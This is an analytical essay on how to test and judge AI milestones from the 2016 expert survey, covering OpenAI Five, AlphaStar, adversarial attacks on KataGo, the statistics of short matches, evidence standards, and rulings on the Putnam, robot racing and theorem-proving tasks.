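OpenAI gave two reasons for using data instead of pixels. It wanted to study planning and high-level decisions rather than whether a program could recognise a hero on a screen, and it wanted to avoid the computing power needed to render the screen in every training game. Berner and colleagues accept that the program's view differed from a person's, but don't believe that this seriously undermines the comparison with human players.

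The first reason is fair for a research project, because reading pixels is a separate skill and failing at it would have revealed little about strategy. But it doesn't justify letting the program see everything at once. OpenAI could have reduced that advantage without rendering images, as DeepMind did in 2019 by withholding data from outside the camera's view. OpenAI believed the advantage made little difference, but this remains untested because it reported no match or experiment in which its program had to choose where to look.

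OpenAI argued that the program would probably have played better if it had learned to make the scripted decisions too. The team had been replacing scripts one at a time, and stopped when the program was already beating the best players. Each replacement risked disrupting the training, since the program might quickly learn never to use a new action. This account seems reasonable, and the scripts are the least troubling of the restrictions in a contest against people.

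For the heroes, OpenAI had an experiment. It trained several versions of the program with pools of different sizes, and compared how long each took to reach the same TrueSkill ratings. The measure was

speed-up = training needed by the 17-hero version / training needed by the other version

With 80 heroes the speed-up was about 0.8, so training was about 20% slower. By this formula, reaching the same rating takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much training, but Berner and colleagues suggest that a full-sized run with the larger pool would have reached a similarly high level with about 20% more.

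The slowdown from adding heroes is surprisingly small, given that the number of possible line-ups grows enormously. This suggests that most of what the program learns, such as when to fight and when to retreat, applies to any hero. But the experiment covered only the early part of training, on a much smaller scale than the run that beat OG, and the last steps to professional level may depend far more on the details of each hero. The test games also used only five heroes, to keep the comparison fair between versions, so they measured the slowdown on those five and not how well the program played the other 75.

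OpenAI's attempt to expand the pool to 25 heroes was less encouraging, since the program stayed below professional level with the new ones. The experiment makes it only plausible that OpenAI could have handled the full game with more time and money.

### Musk's terms for Grok 5

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best League of Legends team to play Grok 5 on terms that seem to address the complaints about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. According to Sheep Esports, Musk said Grok 5 would see the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and would play no faster than a human.

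The physical camera is the best part of this proposal. It settles three disputes at once, because a program that watches a monitor has no access to hidden data, can't read every unit's exact health at the same instant, and has to move the game's own camera to see the rest of the map. It also resembles the StarCraft task on the 2016 list, which gives the program a video of the screen. The other terms are too loose to run a match on:

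| Term | What Musk specified | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | A camera on the monitor, with 20/20 vision | Whether the program also gets the game's sound |
| Reactions | No faster than a human's | Which human, and whether the limit applies to every reaction or to the average |
| Commands | Clicks no faster than a human's | The period for counting them, the keyboard, and the accuracy of the aim |
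| Team | Grok 5 against the best human team | Whether one copy plays all five characters or five copies play one each, and what the copies may tell each other |
| The game | League of Legends | The characters allowed, the version and the number of games |

The most important omission is the period over which clicks are counted. AlphaStar met the same kind of "no faster than a human" limit on average in December 2018, while outpacing MaNa in every important battle. How the team is arranged could matter almost as much. Five human players each see one screen and have to talk to each other, whereas a single program watching five monitors would have five views of the map and no need to talk.

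Most people in the sport who commented expected T1, the team that accepted the challenge, to win. The former professional Doublelift promised to shave his head if he ever lost to Grok. The limit on reaction time may not handicap a very large language model. Musk had announced that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and a model of that size may struggle to respond within a quarter of a second.

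No reports of the match had appeared by early December 2026, and it had almost certainly not taken place, because Grok 5 wasn't out. xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of the year. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8, a smaller step in the series, had only just entered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported on 7 December that Grok 5 had still not appeared and that Musk had suggested in November that it might be two or three months away.

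## How many games to play, and against whom

After the two sides agree on terms, the organisers still have to choose the opponents and the number of games. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs are a useful example because OpenAI published their losses as well as their wins.

### OpenAI's results from 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one-on-one, a smaller form of the game that appears in some tournaments. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that on 7 August the program beat the former professional Blitz 3–0 and the professionals Pajkatt 2–1 and CC&C 3–0. It beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 on 9 August and Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 on 10 August. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International.

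The bot changed during that week, so these results don't all come from the same version. Pajkatt won his game by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early, which the bot had never encountered, and OpenAI then added the purchase to the bot's training. Sumail also played the previous day's version and beat it 2–1. On the day of the Dendi match, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) described the bot as undefeated against Sumail, which was true only of the newest version.

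Berner and colleagues list the main matches of its successor, OpenAI Five:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals (the "Benchmark") | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | 0–1 |
| 23 August 2018 | A team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0–1 |
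| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The Benchmark score combines two different tests. OpenAI put the human team at the 99.95th percentile of players, and the program won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up of heroes for the program. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning that game at 2.9% before it began, and it lost.

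The opponents at The International were much stronger. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It had trained for only six days with the normal courier rule, though OpenAI didn't blame the losses on that.

After losing two games at The International in August 2018, the program trained for almost eight more months and won twelve games in a row against professional teams. OpenAI reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. The older version was playing those games on an unfamiliar patch, but its two losses in 2018 are still weak evidence about the version that beat OG.

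### What a short match proves

If two sides are evenly matched, each has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of winning the first two games. A 2–0 win is therefore quite likely even if the winner is no better than the loser.

To see what a run of wins does prove, suppose that the program wins each game with the same probability p, whatever happened in the games before. The chance of n straight wins is then pⁿ. If p is so low that the run would happen less than 5% of the time, we can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The lowest value that survives is

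p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Straight wins | True win rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 12 | 78% |

A team that wins only 22% of its games against OG would still beat them 2–0 in about one in twenty matches. Five straight wins is the shortest winning streak that shows a program is better than its opponent.

The run of twelve wins from October to April is much better evidence than the two games against OG. But the 78% averages over four teams, several versions of Dota 2 and a program that was still improving, and it includes games in which the two sides didn't draft their own heroes, so it isn't an estimate of how often the final program would have beaten OG.

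The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which they aren't when people learn from one game to the next. OpenAI Five beat Team Secret in 17 minutes in their first game, then lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. Team Secret may have worked out how to play against it, as professionals do when they prepare for an opponent, but three games are too few to prove it.

Suppose a program has a 90% chance of winning each of its first three games against a human team, but only a 10% chance in each later game because the team has found a weakness. It would win a best-of-three match about 97% of the time, but on average only four or five games in a series of 20.

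Arteezy's ten losses have the same problem. If the games were independent, they would show that the bot beat him more than 74% of the time. But he played them all on one day, against a program that was new to him, and said afterwards that Sumail could figure it out. Ten games against ten different players would have been better evidence of how the bot did against professionals in general, but weaker evidence of whether one determined player could learn to beat it.

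### The public Arena

OpenAI knew that people could beat its one-on-one bot with clever tricks, and wanted to find out whether they could beat OpenAI Five the same way. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anybody play against the program online, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes straight after the heroes were chosen. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. Most players who left probably expected to lose, but a few will have had a bad connection or something else to do, so the fairest figure is between the two.

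Both figures mostly reflect who chose to play. According to GamesBeat, the players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, far above a typical player's. The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional side from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. If only professional teams had entered, the program would surely have lost more than 1% of its games.

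For the question OpenAI was asking, repeated wins by the same team matter more than the average. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams that beat the bot, so at most four of them won more than once. The leading team had probably found a strategy that worked if it lost only a few games, but it may just have been good and persistent if it lost dozens.

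No trick for beating the program spread during the event, which is a good sign. But players played it for an average of only two and a half hours, enough for about three full games.

### AlphaStar on the ladder

AlphaStar's anonymous run on the European StarCraft II ladder in 2019 gave it many different opponents near its own level.

Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions of AlphaStar. The first had only learned to imitate human games, and it played 30 games with each race. The second, from the middle of training, played 60 with each race, but players worked out what it was after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped that test while the rating was still rising. The final version started from the second version's rating and played 30 more games with each race. DeepMind spread these games over several accounts to make it harder to spot.

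To turn the results into a rating, the researchers used Blizzard's own model. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around a fixed skill, and that whoever performs better on the day wins. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that a player rated r beats one rated s is

P(win) = Φ((r − s)/568)

As in the formula for the best of n players, Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. A player has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and an 80% chance of beating one rated about 480 points lower. AlphaStar's rating is the value of r that makes its actual wins and losses most likely.

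The team checked the method on TLO's last 200 matches. It gave him 6,334 points, and Blizzard's average figure for him was 6,336. His rating is also a useful point of comparison for AlphaStar's:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Expected win rate against a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. The remaining 0.2% is about 180 people, including those meant by a milestone about "the best". Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* accurately said below its headline that AlphaStar had beaten "all but the very best humans". If the best player were rated 7,000, AlphaStar's Protoss would have about a 10% chance of winning each game under the model.

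The ratings are also imprecise. By the same model, a rating based on 30 games against equal opponents has a 95% margin of error of about 250 points either way. AlphaStar was probably better with Protoss than with Zerg, but the gap between its Protoss and Terran ratings could be due to chance.

At Blizzard's convention that November, AlphaStar reportedly won four games out of five against Serral, one of the very best players, but he couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. Even without that handicap, four wins out of five would only show that AlphaStar's true win rate against him was above 34%.

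### Ratings among programs

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI used TrueSkill in a similar way, but measured their program against other programs. They kept a pool of 83 reference agents, rated from 0 for one that played at random to 254 for the version that beat OG. A new version played 750 games against agents close to its own level, more than any human team could provide, and the process took about two hours.

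On OpenAI's scale, a lead of about 8.3 points means an 80% win rate. The win rate is roughly Φ(gap/9.9), so twice that lead, 16.6 points, gives about 95%. The formula also matches the paper's figure of about 85% for a lead of ten points.

Such a scale measures progress well, but placing professional players on it requires games against them. Every rating of this kind also describes a player with a single number, so it implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This can fail when C has an exploit that works against A.

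### Exploits

While professionals were losing to the one-on-one bot in August 2017, OpenAI set it up at an event at The International and let people try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player gets the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appear, and keeps doing it until dozens are following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually falls.
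- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, make the player's hero faster than the bot's at the start. The player uses this to get an early kill, and then needs only one more.
- **An early burst of damage.** The player lands three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in quick succession at the very start. This takes a lot of skill, though several highly rated players managed it.

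The first two depend much more on an odd idea than on playing well. Sumail had called the bot unbeatable just after losing six games in a row.

OpenAI could counter each trick once it knew about it, as it had done with Pajkatt's magic wand. The Go program KataGo is a harder case, because researchers have spent years trying to fix its weaknesses. It is the strongest Go program available to the public and plays far better than any human.

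Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position, but had no access to the network's internals. It trained only on its own side of the games, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the team blocked that method, they trained a new adversary that used a better one. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much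 stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat the same adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, and no set of ratings can describe that cycle. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

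In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer network. By the same reasoning as for short matches, that result puts its true win rate below 6%. But after the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games, even with KataGo searching much deeper.

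Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again, along with two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced its type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the design. They trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | What the new attack does | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examines per move |
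|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same, May 2024 version | Uses a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Uses a long ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Uses a ring with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped. Deeper search reduced the third attack's win rate to 4%, although another attacker still won 42% of games against the same defence at 65,536 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same work, reports that a further attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% as the search deepened. Still, every defence that stopped the known attacks failed against a new one, and a human expert could copy several of the new attacks.

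A fighting game gave results similar to those from Go, so Go may not be unusual in this respect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents for *Street Fighter* and measures how exploitable each one is by freezing it and training an opponent against it. Training against a varied group of opponents made the agents harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moments.

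DeepMind also trained AlphaStar in a varied group, a "league" that included agents called exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the main agents so that the main agents would learn to fix them. This probably made AlphaStar harder to exploit than the version that MaNa beat by harassing its base. The ladder run couldn't confirm this, because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the run doesn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

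### A test plan

The number of games needed depends on how much better the system is than its opponent. Suppose a system must win at least 12 of 16 games to pass. A system that is only as good as its opponent passes about 4% of the time. One that wins 80% of its games passes about 80% of the time, but one that wins 60% passes only 17% of the time. The organisers would need about 150 games to have a good chance of showing that a system with a 60% win rate is better than its opponent. In Dota 2 that is more than 110 hours of play, which no professional team is likely to agree to.

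The first-to-six match in the Dota 2 specification earlier is more lenient. Evenly matched sides each win it half the time, which suits a milestone about matching the best players, but a system that wins only 27% of its games would still win such a match once in twenty tries. The plan below is for somebody who wants proof that a system is better than the best players:

1. Rate the system on a public ladder under anonymous accounts. In StarCraft II, 200 games bring the margin of error down to about 100 points. If the rating is well below the top professionals', there is no need to pay for a match yet.
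2. Freeze the system and let the invited professionals practise against it for two weeks. They will then do most of their learning before the games that count.
3. Play 16 games, four against each of four top opponents, and require 12 wins. Fix the number beforehand, because a developer who may stop at any time can stop after a lucky run.
4. Open the system to the public for a month, with a prize for beating it repeatedly. Any team that wins twice plays ten new games, and only those count as evidence of an exploit. Among thousands of teams, a few may win twice by luck.
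5. Pay an independent group to train an adversary against the frozen system, with a budget of about 15% of the system's own training. Then give the recordings to professionals and see whether they can copy what it does.
6. Publish every game, list the abandoned ones separately, and give the score against each opponent. A total of 12–4 could mean three wins each by 4–0 and a 0–4 loss to the one player who found a weakness.

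## Deciding whether a milestone has been met

After a test, somebody has to judge whether the result meets the milestone as worded. In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did this for all 32 tasks on the 2016 list in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of them, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, which is wide for a list on which every task should get a yes or a no.

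Levermore published a reason for each ruling, and readers disputed several of them in the comments. Within days, two rulings changed in opposite directions, so the total stayed at ten, though the forecasters' Brier score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Where the wording failed

Levermore first counted the StarCraft task as met. A commenter objected that AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore decided that "the best human Starcraft 2 players" meant the very best, not professionals in general, and changed the ruling to not met. AlphaStar had won most of its games against Serral, but he played them under restrictions.

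The task requires a program to work from video of the screen, which AlphaStar never did either. Another commenter still thought the task was feasible, arguing that a lab could remove the speed limit DeepMind had deliberately put on AlphaStar and train an image classifier to turn the screen into the data AlphaStar needed. The task's wording does allow unlimited speed. But in a small DeepMind experiment, programs with looser speed limits were weaker, and nobody had shown that a classifier could keep up with a large battle. The argument makes the task plausible for a lab with a year to work on it, but doesn't prove that it was feasible.

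The other ruling to change was on explaining a machine's moves in a computer game. Levermore switched it to met after playing Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. Levermore also asked ChatGPT to imagine watching Agent57, a DeepMind program, play an Atari game, and got a clear account of what the program was doing and why. ChatGPT had not seen a game, so it made the account up. The account may still satisfy the task, which requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman" but doesn't require it to be true.

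In the Python task, a system has to write code for a simple algorithm, such as the sorting algorithm quicksort. Under the task's wording, the system "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought the milestone had not been met, because models such as OpenAI's Codex had trained on public code that includes quicksort. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives after training, just as a StarCraft program "given a video of the screen" may train on other things.

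The rest of the list supports Levermore's reading, because AI Impacts wrote "training only on" when it wanted to limit training, as in the Go task. But the examples of quicksort would be pointless if the system already knew the algorithm, so Stein-Perlman is probably right about the task's purpose.

Levermore's ruling on the sorting task is harder to defend. A system has to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training, without being told the form of the solution. Levermore counted this as met because of a paper on an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard C++ routine. The paper shows that the algorithm is fast, but the task requires a system to work out how to sort. Stein-Perlman eventually deferred to Levermore, but insisted that language models should not count.

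The high-school history essay was hard to judge because there was little public evidence. ChatGPT had been out for about three months, and one commenter was surprised that Levermore hadn't counted the task as met, since writing such essays seemed to be one of its main uses. Levermore had looked for a complete ChatGPT essay with a high mark and found only poor results. A teacher had given two history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and a university essay had barely passed with 53. A commenter then pointed to essays by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and Levermore agreed that they were good enough. Levermore still ruled the task not met because Bing had come out too late, but accepted that OpenAI had obviously built the model earlier. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", that should have been enough to count the task as met.

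AI had still not beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2023, although the median respondent in 2016 gave a 50% chance that it would do so within four years and a 90% chance within six. When a commenter asked why such a simple game should be so hard, Levermore replied that the experts had expected it to be easy and that no lab seemed to have seriously tried.

Some disagreements came from misremembering the task. One commenter planned to judge the speech transcription milestone unmet because AI was still worse than the best human transcribers, but agreed with Levermore after learning that the task requires only the level of "a typical human". Anyone who publishes a ruling should print the full text of the task next to it.

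### Four causes and what to do about them

These disputes have four main causes:

- The bar is unclear, as with "the best human players".
- The permitted inputs or training are unclear, as with "given only".
- The survey asked what was feasible, but a checker can usually see only what somebody has done.
- Nobody has tried the task.

When it is unclear what would count as meeting a milestone, the simplest remedy is to name a judge in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 question about when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The answer depends on METR's published time-horizon estimates, so nobody has to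 argue about what counts as an eight-hour task.

Different judges can score the same work differently. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had AI models grade proofs from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, then checked the grades by hand. The human reviewers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also gave it 47.0%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%. If the milestone were half marks, Claude would meet it under Gemini's grading but not under GPT-5.4's or the human reviewers'.

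Human juries also score answers differently from programs. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors from the International Linguistics Olympiad graded AI answers that a program had already scored. The ranking stayed the same, but the jurors gave the two strongest models about four points more than the program had, and three weaker entries 12 to 14 points less. The program had given no credit for correct explanations in prose and too much credit for answers that merely resembled the right one.

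The judge also needs a deadline. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI run at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad that the official graders scored at 30 points out of 42. When the contest ended, the system's own verifiers had scored the run at about 32. The system kept searching afterwards and found a proof that independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. A milestone of 32 points would need to specify whose score counts, and at what time.

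When the inputs are unclear, the milestone needs an evidence standard, which states what a developer must submit and what the system may have seen. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, has a strict standard under which the main score counts only proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two independent checkers must accept each proof and confirm that it proves the original statement, not an easier one with the same name. No AI model acts as a judge.

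*OpenFrontiers* also addresses whether the system had already seen the answer, which is the question behind the quicksort dispute. For each model, it can exclude problems whose key mathematics came from an earlier model in the same family, and problems with evidence of a solution from before the model's training cutoff. For a cutoff of 30 June 2026, this leaves 15 problems for OpenAI's models, 30 for Anthropic's and 32 for other models. A fair test of the Python task would similarly need an algorithm invented after the model's training.

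A fallback rule sets how to judge a milestone if the evidence is missing or the test changes. METR updated its benchmark on 8 May 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was still open. The institute had asked for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, and forecasters started from 1.5 hours. If an update changes how METR measures the horizon, a forecast of three hours could come true or fail for that reason alone. The institute could avoid this by tying the question to the benchmark version in use on the day the survey opened, and specifying an alternative in case METR stops publishing that version.

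Milestones about feasibility need a fallback too, because a lab may be able to do something but never try. When a commenter asked how much this mattered, Levermore considered four tasks: Angry Birds, laundry, Go with limited practice, and Atari games after 20 minutes of play. After less than 15 minutes' thought, Levermore guessed that top labs would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of them if they had attempted them a year earlier. Two extra successes would have raised the total from 10 to 12.

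It is easier to define the milestone by what somebody has publicly done by the deadline, and to count it as unmet if there is no public result. The Metaculus question on beating a top-10 StarCraft player closed as a no on this basis in 2023. If feasibility matters and nobody has publicly done the task, a panel of engineers from rival labs could vote on whether a lab could do it within a year.

When nobody tries a task, a prize may help if it is large enough to interest a team that could win it. Angry Birds already had a competition in 2016, which AI Impacts mentioned in the task description, but it evidently didn't attract the biggest labs. A prize also has its own rules on evidence, which may delay the award. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem but waits at least two years after publication before it pays. A milestone worded as "an AI wins a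 Millennium Prize" could therefore resolve years after the proof.

### The Putnam exam, a robot race and StarCraft

Of the recent rulings, the one on the Putnam task has the best evidence. The exam has 12 problems worth 10 points each. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the competition, reports in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) that the top human score in December 2025 was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2.

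Dekoninck and colleagues had the official graders mark AI solutions to the same exam. The graders knew the solutions came from AI but not which model had written each one. The best entry, a DeepSeek model in a system that checks and revises its own proofs, scored 86%, or about 103 points. That would have placed it among the top three human contestants, seven points behind the winner.

Another program did better but took longer. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them before the exam ended. One solution was 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to generate, longer than the six hours students get for the whole exam. Counting only the proofs it finished in time, AxiomProver would have scored about 80 points.

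The milestone is met, because the 2016 task requires matching the best human entrants but sets no time limit. Under exam conditions, the 2025 results would have fallen just short of the top human score. Later systems provide stronger evidence. *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, published in October 2026, describes one that solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past exams, though the models' training data may have included solutions to old problems.

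The robot race is harder to judge. The 2016 task is for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km through city streets. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that the robot steered itself and that the human runners followed the same route in separate lanes.

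Lightning averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km over 21 km. No person has run even a single 5 km in under 12 minutes. A second Lightning finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, which the task's wording doesn't exclude. The survey question was whether the task was feasible, and Lightning's pace is enough to show that it is, even though the event wasn't a 5 km race and the world's fastest runners weren't there.

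No program seems to have beaten the best StarCraft II players while playing from a video of the screen. Two tests in 2026 used *Brood War*, the expansion of the original StarCraft, to see how general AI models handle this kind of game. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches between models and found that none played above beginner level. The older models tended to treat the game as turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. The best model won all 18 of its games at fewer than 13 actions per minute.

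McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model an hour to write a program that plays *Brood War*. The best model's programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. These results are weak evidence about the milestone, because the models had no special training for the game and a lab that wanted to win would train a system for months. But they show that general progress in AI has not yet been enough on its own to achieve the StarCraft task.

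### Laundry, LEGO, songs and books

Robots have folded clothes in public for some time, including one shown by the robotics company Physical Intelligence in October 2024. But the folding milestone requires the quality and speed of the median clothing-shop employee, so judging it takes a timed comparison with shop staff. The LEGO milestone covers "any LEGO set", so it needs a test with several unfamiliar sets. No public demonstration seems to have met either standard.

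The pop song milestone, "good enough to reach the US Top 40", could require a song to reach the Top 40 or only to be of that quality. AI-made songs have already reached smaller charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, which takes far fewer sales than the Top 40. The song didn't reach the Top 40, but someone could argue that a song of its quality would do so with a famous singer's name on it.

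The bestseller task has the same ambiguity, but the ruling is less open to dispute because no AI-written novel is known to have reached the *New York Times* list on its merits. In both cases, the simplest standard of evidence would be an actual place on the chart. The judge would also have to find out how much of the work a person did.

### Have machines met the theorem-proving milestone?

The theorem-proving task requires a system to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously". The theorems must be publishable in top mathematics journals "today", and the system must think of them itself. Levermore ruled in 2023 that AI had not met the milestone. Most of the evidence that could change this ruling dates from the second half of 2026.

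In June, mathematicians gave AI models a second batch of research problems in the First Proof test. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best model's score at "six or seven" out of ten. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 research papers with solutions created by AI, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude.

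An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the standard for theorem quality, since any top journal would want to publish it. The original proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so no referee could read it in the usual way. Brumfiel (2026), in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?*, reported on 28 November that mathematicians were still working through it. But a computer can check the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the day after its release.

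The word "today" fixes the standard at that of 2016, which makes this condition easier to meet. Journals may start to reject results that AI can produce easily, but a theorem that a top journal would have published in 2016 still counts.

"Routinely" is harder to judge, because a count of papers doesn't show their quality or how many attempts failed. Nobody knows how many of the 722 a top journal would accept. If only one in twenty were good enough, that would still be 36 from a single release. At least some of them impressed specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative" and found that both used a technique from Sauer's own work. Tim Santens had thought another of the results "complete science fiction". The Tom's Guide headline *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems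 in a weekend* gives an even larger number, but an unsolved problem may not be important enough for a top journal.

Publicly available models are less dependable. Dekoninck and colleagues take new results from recent papers and ask models to prove them in Lean. In September the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2%, equivalent to 25 of the 53 results. A reviewer had already removed statements whose proofs would be too hard to write in Lean, and without that step the models score close to zero. This suggests proving research theorems in Lean isn't yet routine for public models, though a system needs to use Lean only if the evidence standard requires it. The October release makes "routinely" a fair description of how the laboratories' strongest systems perform.

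The Riemann proof does not meet the 2016 task's requirement of working "autonomously", because a human helped produce it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes it as the work of a mathematician with help from AI. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in words quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. As a joint effort, the proof would still meet the wording of the LEAP (2025) question on Millennium Prize problems.

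The October papers are better evidence of autonomy, since AI created the solutions. A strict judge would still want to know who picked the problems, who discarded the failures and whether anyone steered the system between attempts. Logs of the runs could show this, so an evidence standard for the task should require them.

The condition "generating the theorems to prove" has the least support. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis more than 160 years before Claude proved it. Reactions to the October release refer to solutions by problem number, which suggests that the system was working through a list. In January 2026, Axiom described the usual arrangement as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs."

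The hard part of producing a new theorem is choosing a statement that mathematicians will care about. A computer can easily produce trivial ones. If it multiplies two random hundred-digit numbers, the resulting equation is true and probably nobody has written it down before, but no journal would publish it.

Some tests come close to this. In August, 25 of the 57 questions in one of Dekoninck and colleagues' benchmarks asked for a value that was unknown until the source paper appeared. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of that month's questions correctly. In such cases the model works out what the theorem says, but a person has already asked the question. The benchmark also checks only the answer, not a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues list conjecturing among the abilities they don't yet test.

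Researchers ran a small experiment on choosing what to investigate. They gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find a topic for their website and write a post about it. Only one, Claude Opus, produced a relevant post with new insights, and it still needed editing. Two others wrote strong technical posts, but each post stuck to a single problem and was hard for a general reader to follow. The experiment tested communication as much as the choice of topic, and four posts are a tiny sample. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a system good at proving theorems will also be good at choosing which ones to prove.

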